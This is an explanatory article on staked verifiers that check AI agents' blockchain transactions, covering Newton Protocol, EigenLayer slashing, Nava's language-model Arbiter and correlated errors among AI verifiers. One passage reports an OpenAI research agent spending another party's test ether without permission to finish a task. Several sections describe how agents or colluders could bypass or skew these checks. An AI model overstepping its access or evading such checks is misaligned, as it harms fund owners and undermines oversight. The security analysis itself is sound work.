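# Staked third-party verifiers for AI agent actions, what slashing deters and what delay breaks

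## How a staked check on an agent's action works

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as sending a payment or calling a software tool. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them, so the people whose money is at risk may want somebody else to check an action before it happens. A staked verifier, which several systems call an operator, is an independent node (a computer and the person or company that runs it) that does this check. It has locked up money, called its stake, that it can lose if it approves wrongly. Slashing means taking some or all of that stake after somebody has established a fault.

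Most working examples guard payments and trades on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. A blockchain can run smart contracts, programs that hold money and release it only on conditions fixed in their code. One contract can hold the verifier's stake while another holds the funds that the agent wants to move. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken transfer, but blockchain payments are hard to undo, so any objection needs to come before the transfer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI.

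### One swap, from proposal to execution

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of $50,000 in a dollar-pegged token, and the agent proposes to swap all of it for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The company's written rules allow trades of up to $60,000, on two named exchanges, at a price no more than 1% worse than the market's. Newton Protocol, a service that checks blockchain transactions against such rules, is a working example of how this trade could be checked.

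According to Newton Protocol's *Core Concepts*, the agent submits a description of the swap, called an intent, before sending the swap itself. The intent specifies who pays, who receives, how much, on which blockchain, and which function of which contract will run. A gateway server passes the intent to the operators. Each operator fetches the outside data the rules require (here, the price of ether), applies the rules, and signs the result with its private key.

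Each operator's signature is weighted by its stake. Under the default settings in Newton Protocol's *Consensus & Security*, a verdict stands only if operators holding at least 67% of the total stake, the quorum, sign it. If ten operators have staked $100,000 each, at least seven must sign. According to Newton Protocol's *BLS Attestation Protocol*, the software saves time by waiting only until it has enough signatures, then combines them into one short signature that a contract can verify in a single step. The signed verdict, with an expiry point attached, is called the attestation. The agent submits the swap and the attestation to the contract that holds the company's money, and the contract either executes the swap or refuses it.

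This is a blocking check, meaning it must finish before the action can execute. It works because the contract controls the money. If the agent also had a key that could move the $50,000 directly, it could bypass the operators. The check delays the action, and ether's price keeps moving while the operators work.

An optimistic check runs after the agent acts, so it doesn't delay the action. The system accepts a result at once, and anyone who objects can dispute it within a fixed period, called the challenge window, to have its signers slashed. If the company relied on an optimistic check alone, the agent would trade immediately and the verifiers would review the trade afterwards. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies services in which a staked provider answers queries with an AI model and faces random audits. The paper models the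 provider as collecting its fee on delivery, because holding the fee back until a possible audit would restore the delay that the design is meant to avoid.

Newton combines both kinds of check. The swap has to wait for the quorum's approval, which can then be disputed. Newton Protocol's *Slashing and Challenge Mechanism* gives a default challenge window of 100 blocks, about 20 minutes, but the agent may use the approval immediately. If a corrupt quorum approves a bad swap, the swap will probably go through before anyone proves the approval was wrong.

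A draft on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site makes the same distinction. Under the proposal, a guard contract would require a proof before an agent's action executes. The draft contrasts this with ERC-8004, a standard for recording an agent's identity, reputation and validations after it has acted. It calls such records "useless for interdiction", though useful for deciding whom to deal with.

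### Why a signature is not enough

A digital signature shows that whoever holds a certain key endorsed a certain message, but not that they checked anything first. An operator running a short script that signs every request produces signatures just as valid as those of an operator that compares the swap's price with the market.

A careless operator who signs without checking earns more than a careful one, as long as bad verdicts go unpunished. If the fee for a verdict is r and an honest check costs k, the careless operator keeps r and the careful one keeps r − k. Reputation may restrain a well-known company, but a node operator who can return next month under another name has little to protect. People who read the signature also cannot easily tell whether the operator did the check. Draft text on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site proposes labelling every recorded verdict with how it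 was reached, because otherwise self-issued, independent and mathematically proved approvals could all merge "into a single green checkmark".

When a challenge succeeds, Newton's contract uses the combined signature to identify the operators who signed, and slashes them. Operators put up a stake so that they lose money when they are identified this way.

### EigenLayer, where services find their stake

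A new checking service needs operators with a lot of money locked up, and recruiting them from scratch is hard. EigenLayer, a protocol on Ethereum, is designed to solve this problem through restaking, which means pledging stake that already secures one network to secure other services as well. Ethereum's validators, for example, already lock up ether to secure that blockchain. In the talk *EigenLayer*, the protocol's founder, Kannan (2023), described stakers who accept additional slashing conditions on the same capital in order to provide new services, such as bridges between blockchains. Jakobson pointed out in *EigenLayer to Enable Mainnet Slashing on April 17* that restakers can therefore lose money in two ways.

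For its first years, EigenLayer held stake, but services could not slash it, meaning take it as a penalty for bad work. DefiLlama, a site that tracks deposits in blockchain protocols, puts EigenLayer's holdings at $14.9 billion at the end of 2024. Slashing went live on 17 April 2025 (EigenCloud, *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet*; The Defiant, *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17*, 2025). According to the launch announcement from EigenCloud, the platform that now includes EigenLayer, there were 40 services running on the main network, more than 2,000 registered operators and more than 80,000 staking addresses.

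Since the same release, as EigenCloud's *Unique Stake* describes, an operator allocates a portion of its stake to a particular service, and only that service can slash that portion. Without this rule, ten services might each count the same $100,000 as protection, and the first to slash would leave less for the other nine. The rule also makes EigenLayer's total deposits a poor guide to the safety of any one service. The company's swap is protected by the stake that operators have allocated to the service checking it.

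EigenLayer remains the main market for restaked security, but its deposits have shrunk. According to DefiLlama, they fell from a peak of $22.06 billion on 14 August 2025 to $4.18 billion on 2 December 2026, which was still 88.7% of all the restaking the site tracks. The fall is due partly to the price of ether and partly to withdrawals. The Defiant's *ether.fi Removes Restaking From weETH, Nearing A Full EigenLayer Exit* (2026) reported that ether.fi, once the largest business built on EigenLayer, had cut the restaked share of its assets from about half in early 2026 to under 1% by August. Rewards have shrunk faster than deposits, from $19.0 million in January 2025 to about $163,000 in November 2026. At November's rate, deposits earn roughly 0.05% a year from checking other people's work, which is little compared with the cost of checking it properly.

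### The one-round deterrence condition

How much misconduct a given stake can deter is, to a first approximation, a matter of multiplication. Shang and colleagues state the standard test with four quantities:

- c, the probability that somebody audits a given piece of work
- α, the fraction of the stake that a detected fault costs
- S, the stake
- Δ, the gain from cheating

An honest provider earns its fee r. A cheating provider earns r + Δ and, with probability c, loses αS. Its expected earnings are therefore r + Δ − cαS. The fee appears on both sides, because the provider has already collected it by the time of any audit, and so it cancels. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

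c × α × S ≥ Δ.

Suppose a verifier stakes $100,000, with an audit probability of 0.01 and a slashed fraction of 0.2, both illustrative values from the paper. If caught cheating, the verifier loses $20,000. Only one fault in a hundred is caught, so the expected loss is $200, and the stake deters cheating that gains up to $200. The verifier must therefore lock up $500 for every dollar it could gain by cheating.

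| Audit probability c | Fraction slashed α | Stake S | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | $100,000 | $200 |
| 0.01 | 1 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 0.2 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

In the paper's model, the staked party is a provider tempted to run a cheaper AI model than the one it sold, and its auditor is assumed to be honest. The inequality also applies to a verifier that approves an agent's actions, but Δ can then be either the saving from skipping the check or the profit from approving something harmful. The saving is perhaps a few cents, which a $200 stake easily covers. The profit can be much larger. If a verifier's accomplice is on the other side of the company's swap and the price is 10% below the market, the accomplice makes $5,000. To deter that with the same c and α, the verifier would need a stake of $2.5 million.

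A quorum helps only partly. With ten equal operators, the accomplice has to win over seven, and a single successful challenge would cost each of them a fifth of its stake. Their combined expected loss is $1,400, still well below $5,000.

Nobody can be sure of Δ. Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenLayer, concedes that a protocol cannot know every way an attacker might profit, such as through a short position (a bet that a price will fall) held elsewhere. It proposes measuring the victim's loss instead of estimating the attacker's profit. If the service can slash enough stake and give the proceeds to its users to cover their losses, the attacker's motives no longer matter to them. This standard is easier to verify but can be more expensive to meet, because the slashable stake must cover the whole harm.

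The condition covers a single decision. It can fail over many rounds, because each partial slash leaves the verifier with less stake to lose, while the gain from cheating stays the same each round.

### What the condition takes for granted

Even for a single decision, the multiplication is sound only if someone can prove the fault, somebody looks for it, the stake is still there, the verifier cares about money, and the verdict comes in time.

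Faults are easiest to prove when the rules are precise. A provable fault is one that a computer can establish from signed records alone. Newton slashes operators for two such faults, signing a result that contradicts the policy and signing conflicting results for the same task. A challenger re-runs the rules and submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the correct result differs from the signed one. The contract verifies the proof without a vote. But the re-run uses the data that the operators attached. If the price feed was wrong and the operators applied the rules to it faithfully, there is no fault to prove. Allen and colleagues make the more general point that oracles, the components that bring outside data to a blockchain, can show which website a figure came from but not that the figure is true.

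Other bad approvals break no written rule. The swap may satisfy every limit and still be foolish because the company needs the dollars for Friday's payroll. This is a judgement fault, which exists only if people or models agree that the decision was wrong. Eigen Labs uses finer categories. "Objective" faults can be proved, "intersubjective" faults are ones all reasonable observers would agree on, and "subjective" faults are ones they might not. Only the victim can observe some faults, such as a leaked secret. For intersubjective faults, Eigen Labs lists three existing remedies: slashing whoever disagreed with the majority, letting a committee decide, or splitting the blockchain into two versions and letting users abandon the one in which the culprits kept their money. It warns that a dishonest majority can capture the first two.

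According to EigenCloud's *Overview* of slashing, a service on EigenLayer may slash for any reason, even if the fault can't be proved on the blockchain. A verifier can therefore lose its stake for judgement faults, but judges err in both directions. Suppose they miss a fraction m of the bad approvals they review and wrongly condemn a fraction w of the good ones. Honest verifiers then face an expected penalty too, so the deterrent is only the difference between the expected penalties for bad and good approvals, cαS(1 − m − w). With m at 0.2 and w at 0.1, the deterrent falls from $200 to $140. If the judges do no better than a coin toss, the deterrent is zero, however large the stake.

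Somebody also has to check for faults. In the model of Shang and colleagues, the protocol schedules audits, so its designers choose c. Newton lets anyone bring a challenge but requires nobody to, so its designers have to guess c from how diligent they expect strangers to be. Checking costs money and seldom finds anything when faults are rare, so verifiers may stop doing it.

A verifier that expects to be slashed has a reason to withdraw its stake first. EigenCloud's *Safety Delays* gives this as one reason why EigenLayer keeps stake exposed to slashing for a while after its owner asks for it back. EigenCloud's reference table lists the wait as 100,800 blocks, about 14 days, both for withdrawals and for moving stake away from a service. That is ample time for a 20-minute challenge window, but a service that needs longer to reach its verdicts has to ask stakers to accept a longer lock-up. *Stake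 Guarantee Window*, a post on EigenLayer's forum, explains this trade-off.

The assumption that verifiers care about money is weaker under restaking, because the money may not be theirs. Stakers delegate funds to operators, and EigenCloud's *Redistribution is Live on Mainnet* warns that stakers lose money when a service slashes their operator. An operator with $1,000 of its own in a $100,000 stake loses only $200 of its own money in a $20,000 slash, plus any future business. The expected penalty on the operator's own money is then $2. Someone who has stolen an operator's keys loses none of their own money. The same post says a compromised operator could also set up its own service, have that service slash the stake, and collect the proceeds.

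A challenger can punish the signers only while the challenge window is open and their stake is still in place. Someone must object before the swap executes to save the $50,000, because slashing cannot reverse the swap. EigenCloud's *Redistribution* explains that a service can use slashed funds to compensate the people harmed instead of burning the money, but the payment comes only after a seven-day delay, and ether that validators have restaked directly cannot be used this way.

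## Newton Protocol and checks against written rules

A computer can prove a Newton operator wrong because operators apply written rules and make no judgements. Before operators can check the company's swap, a developer has to write the company's limits as a program, which Newton calls a policy. Policies are written in Rego, a language that corporate IT teams already use for compliance rules. A policy reads the proposed transaction, the settings the contract's owner has chosen (such as the $60,000 limit) and any outside data it needs (such as the price of ether), then returns allow or deny. It always gives the same answer for the same data, so a challenger can repeat an operator's work exactly. According to Newton Protocol's *Smart Contract Integration*, a contract can have up to eight policies, and Newton approves a transaction only if all of them allow it.

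### Agreeing on a price

Ten operators that look up the price of ether at slightly different moments will get slightly different answers, but the software can combine their signatures only if they have all signed exactly the same message. Newton therefore checks a transaction in two rounds, which Newton Protocol's *Streaming Consensus Protocol* describes in detail.

In the first round, before anyone applies the policy, the gateway sends a request to all the operators at once. Each operator runs the same small data-fetching program in a sandbox, over its own network connection, and returns the price it found, a timestamp, and a signature that ties the price to that operator.

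The gateway then takes the median of each number. If three operators report $2,990, $3,000 and $3,020, the median is $3,000. If the third operator had reported $30,000 instead, the median would still be $3,000, but the average would be about $12,000. By default, the gateway accepts reported values within 10% of the median, which in this example means from $2,700 to $3,300.

In the second round, the gateway sends the medians, the policy and the intent to the operators. Each operator applies the policy to the median price instead of the price it fetched, signs the result, and returns it. The gateway stops waiting once it has a quorum, so three slow or broken operators out of ten cause no delay.

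Newton also has a faster, single-round mode, in which the gateway prepares the data and sends it out with the policy, and the operators only evaluate and sign. This mode is meant for data that is fixed or already cached, and for policies that need no outside data. It is safe for a fixed list of approved exchanges, because anyone can compare the list with the original. A cached price is riskier, because all ten operators may correctly apply the rules to a number that only the gateway supplied.

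### At the contract

When the agent submits the swap with its approval, the company's contract checks that the approval refers to the company's current policies, names the caller as the sender, and is for the right blockchain. It also rejects expired or already used approvals. If the company replaces its policies, all outstanding approvals stop working, which helps when it finds a mistake in its rules. The owner chooses how long an approval lasts. Newton's sample code uses 25 blocks, about five minutes on Ethereum, and the price may move a lot in that time.

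A contract can verify the signatures in two ways. In standard validation, Newton first records the operators' verdict on the blockchain, and the contract looks it up. This uses roughly 50,000 to 100,000 units of gas, the measure of computation that Ethereum users pay for. In direct validation, the contract verifies the combined signature itself, which uses 200,000 to 500,000 units but avoids waiting for the verdict to be recorded. Newton recommends direct validation for most uses. According to Newton Protocol's *Attestation Flow*, it is the only kind that works in version 3.0 of VaultKit, a toolkit for managing vaults (pooled funds that a smart contract holds).

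The developer still has to make the contract check that a transaction matches the approved intent. Newton's sample contract for direct validation compares the destination, amount and call data (the detailed instructions to the other contract) with those in the intent before executing anything. Without these comparisons, a contract could accept an approval for one swap and then carry out another.

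### What a false approval costs

Newton's engineers compiled the entire Rego interpreter to run inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which executes a program and produces a short proof of its output. This lets challengers prove that operators signed a wrong result under any policy, without building new cryptography for each one. Newton Protocol's *Introduction* also describes a challenger program that monitors recorded verdicts for discrepancies.

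Under Newton Protocol's default settings, each signer loses 10% of its stake when a challenge succeeds, though the protocol's governance process can change that share. The swap can execute before the 20-minute challenge window ends, so losses can accumulate before the first slash.

Suppose operators have staked $45 million in total, and the ones who sign a false approval hold $30 million, roughly the 67% they need. If detection is certain, a 10% slash costs them $3 million, so the stake deters gains of up to $3 million (in the one-round condition, c = 1, α = 0.1, S = $30 million). If the false approval releases $20 million to the signers' accomplice, the group still comes out $17 million ahead after the slash. If challengers catch only half of such approvals, the stake deters gains of no more than $1.5 million.

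The signers would need to stake $200 million to deter a $20 million theft, or Newton would have to slash two-thirds of their $30 million stake. The larger slash would also fall on an honest operator whose software had a bug. Newton keeps the penalty proportionate to a single offence, which limits the harm from an accident but leaves large approvals underprotected.

In a July 2026 post on the project's blog, Newton Labs wrote that dishonesty "costs far more than it could ever gain". That is true only while operators would gain less from a dishonest approval than they would lose to slashing. The documented procedure doesn't compare a transaction's value with the stake of the operators who sign it. The company could add a limit based on that stake to its own policy. It has little need to for the $50,000 swap, but a fund with $100 million in one contract has more reason to.

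The signers would have more to lose than their stake. Newton Protocol's *Decentralization Guarantees* describes the operators as vetted legal entities in known jurisdictions, and a company that helped steal $20 million could expect lawsuits and the loss of its business. That risk may well deter signers more than the slash does. But an ordinary contract with a known firm gives the same protection, and a larger stake doesn't increase it.

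The slash is also less certain on other blockchains. Newton's operators keep their stake on Ethereum, while the contract they guard may be on Base, a separate blockchain that is cheaper to use. Newton Protocol's *Cross-Chain Interoperability* explains that contracts on such a chain verify signatures against a copy of the operators' stakes, which the operators update from time to time. Until the next update, an operator that has lost stake on Ethereum still counts at its old weight. A maximum age for the copy limits how long this can last.

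Direct validation adds another gap because the contract may execute a transaction before Newton has recorded the verdict through the regular route. If the recorded verdict later differs from the one the contract used, anyone can challenge the mismatch, but the challenge slashes the signers only on the blockchain where they are registered. On Base, it just cancels the approval, which is too late if the agent has already used it.

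### Correct answers from false inputs

The zero-knowledge proof does not check the data that operators supply, so a group of operators can profit from a false price even if they sign only results computed correctly from that data.

Suppose ether trades at $3,000 and four of ten equal operators agree to report $3,300. The gateway can start computing once a quorum of responses has arrived. If it uses only those responses, and the four are among the first seven, the median is $3,300. The three honest values differ from it by 9.1%, which is within the tolerance. The company's policy allows a price up to 1% worse than the market price, so a swap at $3,333 passes.

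The honest operators apply the policy to the median, find that the swap complies, and sign. The company pays $50,000 for 15 ether worth $45,000, and the accomplice on the other side of the swap makes $5,000. A challenger who re-runs the policy on the recorded price gets the same answer as the operators, and so has no grounds for slashing them.

The four colluders have 40% of the stake, far less than the 67% they would need to forge an approval. In general, a majority of a 67% quorum is about 34% of the operators, just above the limit in Newton Protocol's *Security Properties*, which assumes that fewer than a third of staked operators are hostile. If the gateway waited for all ten responses, as Newton Protocol describes elsewhere, the colluders would need about half of the operators. In both descriptions the median appears to count each operator once, whatever its stake, so several small operators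 could outvote one large one.

Each operator signs the data it fetches, so a false report can be traced to its source, and Newton could expel the operator responsible. But Newton slashes operators only for wrong evaluation and conflicting signatures, not for reporting a false price.

The gateway is another weak point. It decides which responses to count and computes the median, and the published steps for operators do not include comparing that median with the price they fetched themselves. This lets the gateway determine the price, although the threat model treats it as trusted only for "liveness and routing". Operators could reduce this power by refusing to sign whenever the median is too far from their own figure.

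Inputs can also be false without anyone being dishonest. Newton Labs' *Notes from the authorization layer* reports that USR, a token meant to be worth $1, lost 97.5% of its value in 17 minutes in March 2026, while price feeds kept reporting a price of $1 for hours. Ten honest operators reading those feeds would have agreed on $1, and a policy that allowed lending against the token at that price would have passed.

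According to Newton's specification, an attacker must compromise a quorum of independent data paths to distort the input. The operators all run the same data-fetching program with the same configured sources, though, so their separate network connections protect against an attacker who tampers with one connection but not against an error at the source. The policy's author can reduce this risk by querying several unrelated sources and denying the transaction when they disagree.

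The policy itself can also be wrong. Newton Protocol's *AI Agent Security* gives a sample spending limit that compares a transaction's "value" field with a maximum. That field contains only the ether attached to the transaction. The company's dollars are a token, and a token transfer normally has a value of zero, with the amount in the call data, as in the sample request in Newton Protocol's *RPC API*. On its own, the sample rule would let the agent send any amount of the company's dollars, and the operators would keep their stake because they had applied the rule correctly. A sound limit has to read the amount from the call data.

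### Forging an approval and blocking one

Newton's page on decentralization describes a "33% attack", which it explains as "controlling enough stake to produce false attestations". The same page gives a 67% quorum, and the two figures do not fit together. Newton Protocol counts a verdict as valid only when

signed stake ≥ total stake × threshold / 100.

With $45 million staked and a 67% threshold, the signers must together hold $30.15 million in stake. An attacker with 33% has $14.85 million, less than half the required stake. The page on security properties gives the correct rule, that an attacker below the quorum cannot forge a valid combined signature. If no operator has more than 33% of the stake, forging one takes at least three operators.

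The 33% claim therefore understates the stake a forger must control. The page also overstates what the forger would lose, because it counts the full value of the required stake as the cost of an attack. At the default rate, a forger who stakes $30 million loses $3 million and can later withdraw the rest.

An attacker with slightly more than 33% of the stake can block approvals. If operators with 34% refuse to sign, the others have only 66% and cannot reach the quorum. The company's money stays where it is, which is safer than a theft, but waiting can still be expensive for an agent that needs to sell during a crash or add collateral to a loan before the lender seizes the existing collateral. Refusing to sign is not one of Newton's two slashable faults, so operators who block approvals lose their fees and perhaps their place in the network, but none of their stake.

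Blocking may be easier still when the policy needs a price. Under the specification, the gateway rejects any value more than 10% from the median. According to Newton's developer documentation, one such value makes the whole check fail, and "operators are not silently excluded". If the software works this way, one operator out of ten can stop any transaction that depends on a price by reporting an absurd one. The check could also fail by accident if a volatile token's price moves more than 10% while the operators are looking it up. The documentation suggests raising the tolerance or investigating the data source, but a higher tolerance gives colluders more room to distort the price.

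With ten equal operators and the default settings, the attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Operators needed | Slashable under Newton's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forge an approval that contradicts the policy | 7 | Yes, 10% of each signer's stake |
| Push the price up within the tolerance | 4, if the gateway uses only the first 7 responses | No |
| Block all approvals | 4 | No |
| Block an approval that needs a price | 1, if one outlying value fails the check | No |

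These numbers assume a threshold of 67%, but Newton's programming interface lets the caller choose any threshold from 0 to 100 for each request. The caller may be the agent that the check is supposed to restrain. At a threshold of 20, two operators out of ten would be enough. Direct validation checks the quorum, but Newton's integration guide gives no minimum for it. The contract receives the threshold in the task data, so a careful developer would have the contract reject anything below 67.

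### What is running

Newton is live on Ethereum and Base as a beta that handles real money. Newton Labs' *Newton Protocol Mainnet Beta Is Live* announced that policy evaluation "runs across a network of operators secured by EigenLayer". The July 2026 post was more cautious, saying that agreement among many operators would come "once Newton is out of Beta".

The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the later one is more specific. If only one operator evaluates a transaction during the beta, the median is that operator's own figure, the tolerance never applies, and the quorum adds no independent opinion. The user is then trusting one company, much as with an ordinary approval server, although a stake and a fraud proof could still back its signature.

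As of September 2026, Newton Labs' blog listed no announcement that the beta had ended. Developers need the Newton team's approval before they use policies on a main network, according to Newton Protocol's *Integration Guide*. Newton Labs' *The Authorization Layer for the Onchain Economy* introduced the first product, VaultKit, which is for the curators who manage vaults. The documentation also lists wallets for AI agents as a use.

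Newton's published speed figures also differ. Newton promises "sub-second consensus" in its specification and says on its AI agents page that policies evaluate in less than a second. In October 2026, Newton Protocol's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* gave a time of about four seconds for the two-round procedure. A single-round check without data fetching might well take less than a second, but a trade that depends on a current price needs both rounds, so four seconds is the better figure to plan with. The trade then still has to wait for a place in a block.

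Slow responses can make this much longer. By default, the gateway allows up to 30 seconds for the first round and 15 for the second, while a caller's request times out after 30 seconds in total. These delays hardly matter for a monthly supplier payment, but four seconds may be too long for an agent competing with other traders for a price.

### Actions outside the gate

A contract enforces Newton's verdict only if its developer has built in the check. The integration guide's template for an existing contract adds a new, guarded withdrawal function and leaves the old functions unchanged. If an old function can also release money, the agent can call it without approval, so the developer has to guard or remove every such function.

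The owner's key needs protection too, because whoever has it can replace the policies. An agent with the key could set itself a policy that allows everything, and the operators would apply it. Newton recommends putting the key under the control of several people or adding a delay before changes take effect.

Newton's design for agents deals with this by keeping the money in a wallet contract that requires an approval for every transaction, and by giving the agent no other way to spend it. This protects the money in the wallet but does not limit what the agent does with other accounts, websites, or keys it comes across.

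OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its research agents had spent test currency from someone else's wallet without permission to finish a coding task (Engadget, *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*; Protos, *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*). A Newton policy on the agent's own wallet would not have prevented this. The other wallet required only a key, so the agent had no reason to submit an intent, and no operator would have seen the transaction. OpenAI's remedy was to add safeguards against live internet access in such tasks, which restricts what the agent can reach.

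## Nava, UMA and checks that need judgement

Newton can enforce the company's $60,000 limit because the limit is an explicit rule, but people usually give agents looser instructions in ordinary language. Nava, a start-up whose two founders previously worked at EigenLayer, is building a check for such instructions. The check compares each proposed transaction with the user's request, partly by using a language model.

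### Nava's escrow and Arbiter

Nava keeps the user's money in a wallet whose signing key is split among several parties, so the agent cannot spend the money directly. In an example from Nava's *Execution Escrow*, a user tells an agent to "swap 1 ETH for USDC on the best pool". USDC is a dollar-pegged token, and a pool is a fund that traders swap against. The agent chooses a pool, builds the transaction and submits it with the user's request. The wallet releases the ether only when the required approvals arrive, so this is a blocking check, like Newton's.

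Nava's *Arbiter* describes a checking program, also called the Arbiter, that first applies fixed rules such as sanctions lists, spending limits and balance checks. If a transaction breaks any of these, the program rejects it without running the language model, which keeps simple cases fast and cheap. Otherwise, the language model checks whether the transaction matches the request and looks for signs of manipulation, such as a hidden swap into a different token.

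Nava's *The Arbiter* lists 19 fixed checks (though it gives the total as 18) and five that use the language model. A swap on Uniswap, an exchange run by smart contracts, goes through 13 fixed checks and four by the language model. A plain token transfer goes through about eight fixed checks and none by the language model. The checks listed for transfers cover format, sanctions, the token's legitimacy, gas, and exposure to traders who exploit pending transactions. None compares the recipient with the one the user intended, so if a forged invoice tricks an agent into paying the wrong account, the payment could pass.

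Nava records every verdict on its own blockchain, NavaChain. According to Nava, each record contains the checks that ran, the result of each, a combined score, the final verdict and the version of the Arbiter. Kubinec (2026), in *Nava raises $8.3 million in seed funding to keep AI financial agents*, reported that the reasoning behind each decision will also be public, so that other AI systems can refer to it. But Nava's *Architecture Overview* explains that the agent encrypts the request and the proposed transaction before posting them. An outsider can therefore see that a check on intent passed, but may not be able to see the user's request, which they would need to judge whether the check should have passed.

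### Who pays when the Arbiter is wrong

BlockEden.xyz's *Escrow Before Execution* (2026) says that Nava's verifiers put up a stake and lose it if a dispute proves that they approved something the user did not intend. Nava's documentation describes no such arrangement. The functions listed in Nava's *Contracts* let agents submit requests, let verification services answer them, and let Nava add or disable a service. No function takes a deposit from a service or confiscates one. The register of services is "Currently permissioned to Nava Labs", so only the company can add a service. Users choose which registered services must approve a transaction, and how many.

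Nava instead offers compensation. It promises users "financial coverage" on its introductory page, and in the press release announcing its funding, Nava (2026) refers to "escrow, dispute resolution, and economic backstops". Kubinec reported that the company also plans to issue a dollar-pegged token for "underwriting agent action through the protocol". Coverage would help a user who has lost money, but it deters careless approval only if the verifier has to fund it. If users fund it by paying premiums, a verifier that approves a bad swap loses nothing except perhaps its place on the list.

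NavaChain is still a test network, with a main network planned, and Nava's newer documentation labels all three of its products "Developer Preview". For now, users who rely on the Arbiter are trusting a company.

### Slashing whoever disagrees

It would be easy to add a stake to Nava's system but hard to decide when to take it. Suppose the agent in Nava's example chooses a pool that pays $2,988 for the ether over a much less established one that pays $2,991. One careful reviewer might approve, and another might object that "best" meant the best price. Approving the wrong pool is a judgement fault because neither the signed records nor exact re-execution can prove it. The records do not show what the user meant, and re-execution, which EigenAI uses to prove faults, could show only that the language model answered "approve", not whether it should have.

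The usual substitute for proof is to have several verifiers vote and slash those in the minority. This rewards a verifier for predicting how the others will vote. Suppose one swap in a hundred is bad, and ten verifiers have each staked $100,000, with each losing 20% of its stake whenever it votes with the minority.

If the other nine check every swap, a verifier that approves everything is in the minority once in a hundred swaps. That costs it $200 per swap on average, so it is better off paying a few cents to check. But if the other nine approve everything, a verifier that checks carefully loses the same average amount, even though it is right. In both cases, no verifier gains by switching alone. Approving everything costs the verifiers less as a group, because none of them pays to check.

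eOracle's *On-chain-Subjective Slashing Framework*, a design document from a service that brings outside data to blockchains, lists following the majority among the "uninformed voting" strategies that penalties should discourage. It also says penalties should not discourage reports of abrupt changes in a value. Majority-based slashing does badly on both counts, because the first verifier to notice that a token has collapsed is, for a while, in the minority.

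The case for majority voting is that voters who cannot confer need an obvious answer to converge on, and the truth is often the most obvious one. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, attributes the frequent success of token votes to this effect. The effect should be strong when the question is who won a football match, but it is weaker when the question is whether an agent chose the best pool, because voters then have to guess one another's taste.

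### Gaia's comparison of peers

Gaia, a network of people who run language models on their own computers, wants to use agreement among peers for the narrower question of whether a node is running the model it promised. Nodes are grouped into domains, and all the nodes in a domain promise to run the same model with the same reference documents. A popular domain can have more than 1,000 nodes. A node can save money by running a smaller model than it promised. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers alone would reveal the switch.

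The researchers set up three nodes, one running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the other two running Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. They asked each one 20 factual questions, 25 times per question, which gave 1,500 answers. Another model converted every answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar content close together. For each question, the researchers measured the distance between two models' average embeddings and the scatter among each model's repeated answers. They counted two nodes as distinguishable if the distance was more than three times the two scatters added together.

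The average distance was 0.156 between the two Gemma models and about 0.31 between Llama and either Gemma. Llama had the largest scatter, 0.0062. The paper reports that the distances were 32 to 65 times the largest scatter, but its own figures give 25 to 51 times. In a second test, two nodes ran the same Gemma model with different reference documents, one about Paris and one about London. The average distance between them was 0.086, about 12 times the scatter of 0.0072.

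These ratios may overstate how cleanly the models separate. By the paper's formulas, the distance adds up the differences across all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is an average per number. Multiplying the scatter by the square root of 1,536, about 39, puts it on the same scale as the distance. A typical answer then lies 0.17 to 0.24 from its own model's average, about as far as the models' averages lie from one another. A single answer may therefore be weak evidence of which model produced it, but an average over 25 answers is much stronger evidence because averaging cuts the scatter to a fifth.

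The experiment also had only one node per model. It did not test whether honest nodes still give similar answers when their hardware differs or they are under heavy load. The researchers leave that question to further work, but it matters if an outlier can lose money. Under the proposed system, validators approved by Gaia's governing organisation would poll the nodes with random questions over 12-hour periods. Outliers could be suspended, and malicious ones might be slashed. The method assumes that most nodes in a domain are honest. If most had switched to the cheaper model, the honest nodes would be the outliers.

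Even when the comparison works, it identifies which model a node ran, not how good the answer was. The largest distance in the first test, 0.529, came from the question "Who wrote 'Romeo and Juliet'?", which all three models could presumably answer, so the difference was probably in the wording. This is fine for Gaia, because a node that runs the wrong model is in violation whatever it answers. But verifiers judging an agent's swap aren't required to run the same model, and one that used a better model than the others would also stand out.

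### Whether AI verifiers are independent

A quorum of AI verifiers adds safety only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose ten verifiers each miss 10% of bad swaps, and seven must approve before a swap goes ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the quorum will approve about nine bad swaps in a million. If all ten run the same model and make the same mistakes, it will approve one in ten. If half of each verifier's misses come from a blind spot they all share, it will approve about one in twenty, which is only half the rate of a single verifier.

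In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They compared every pair among 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and every pair among 71 models on another 14,042.

| Dataset | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
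| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Verdicts bought from three leading laboratories may therefore be less independent than they appear, and better models may not solve the problem.

The percentages do not carry over directly to a quorum, because two verifiers that can only approve or reject always give the same answer when both are wrong. An operator would need to measure how often verifiers are wrong about the same transaction, using real transactions. The study does show that it is unsafe to assume that verifiers err independently.

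When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it underrated the more accurate models and overrated the less accurate ones, whose wrong answers it marked as right whenever it shared the mistake. If such a judge settled disputed verdicts and decided who got slashed, the best verifier could lose money for catching problems the judge had missed.

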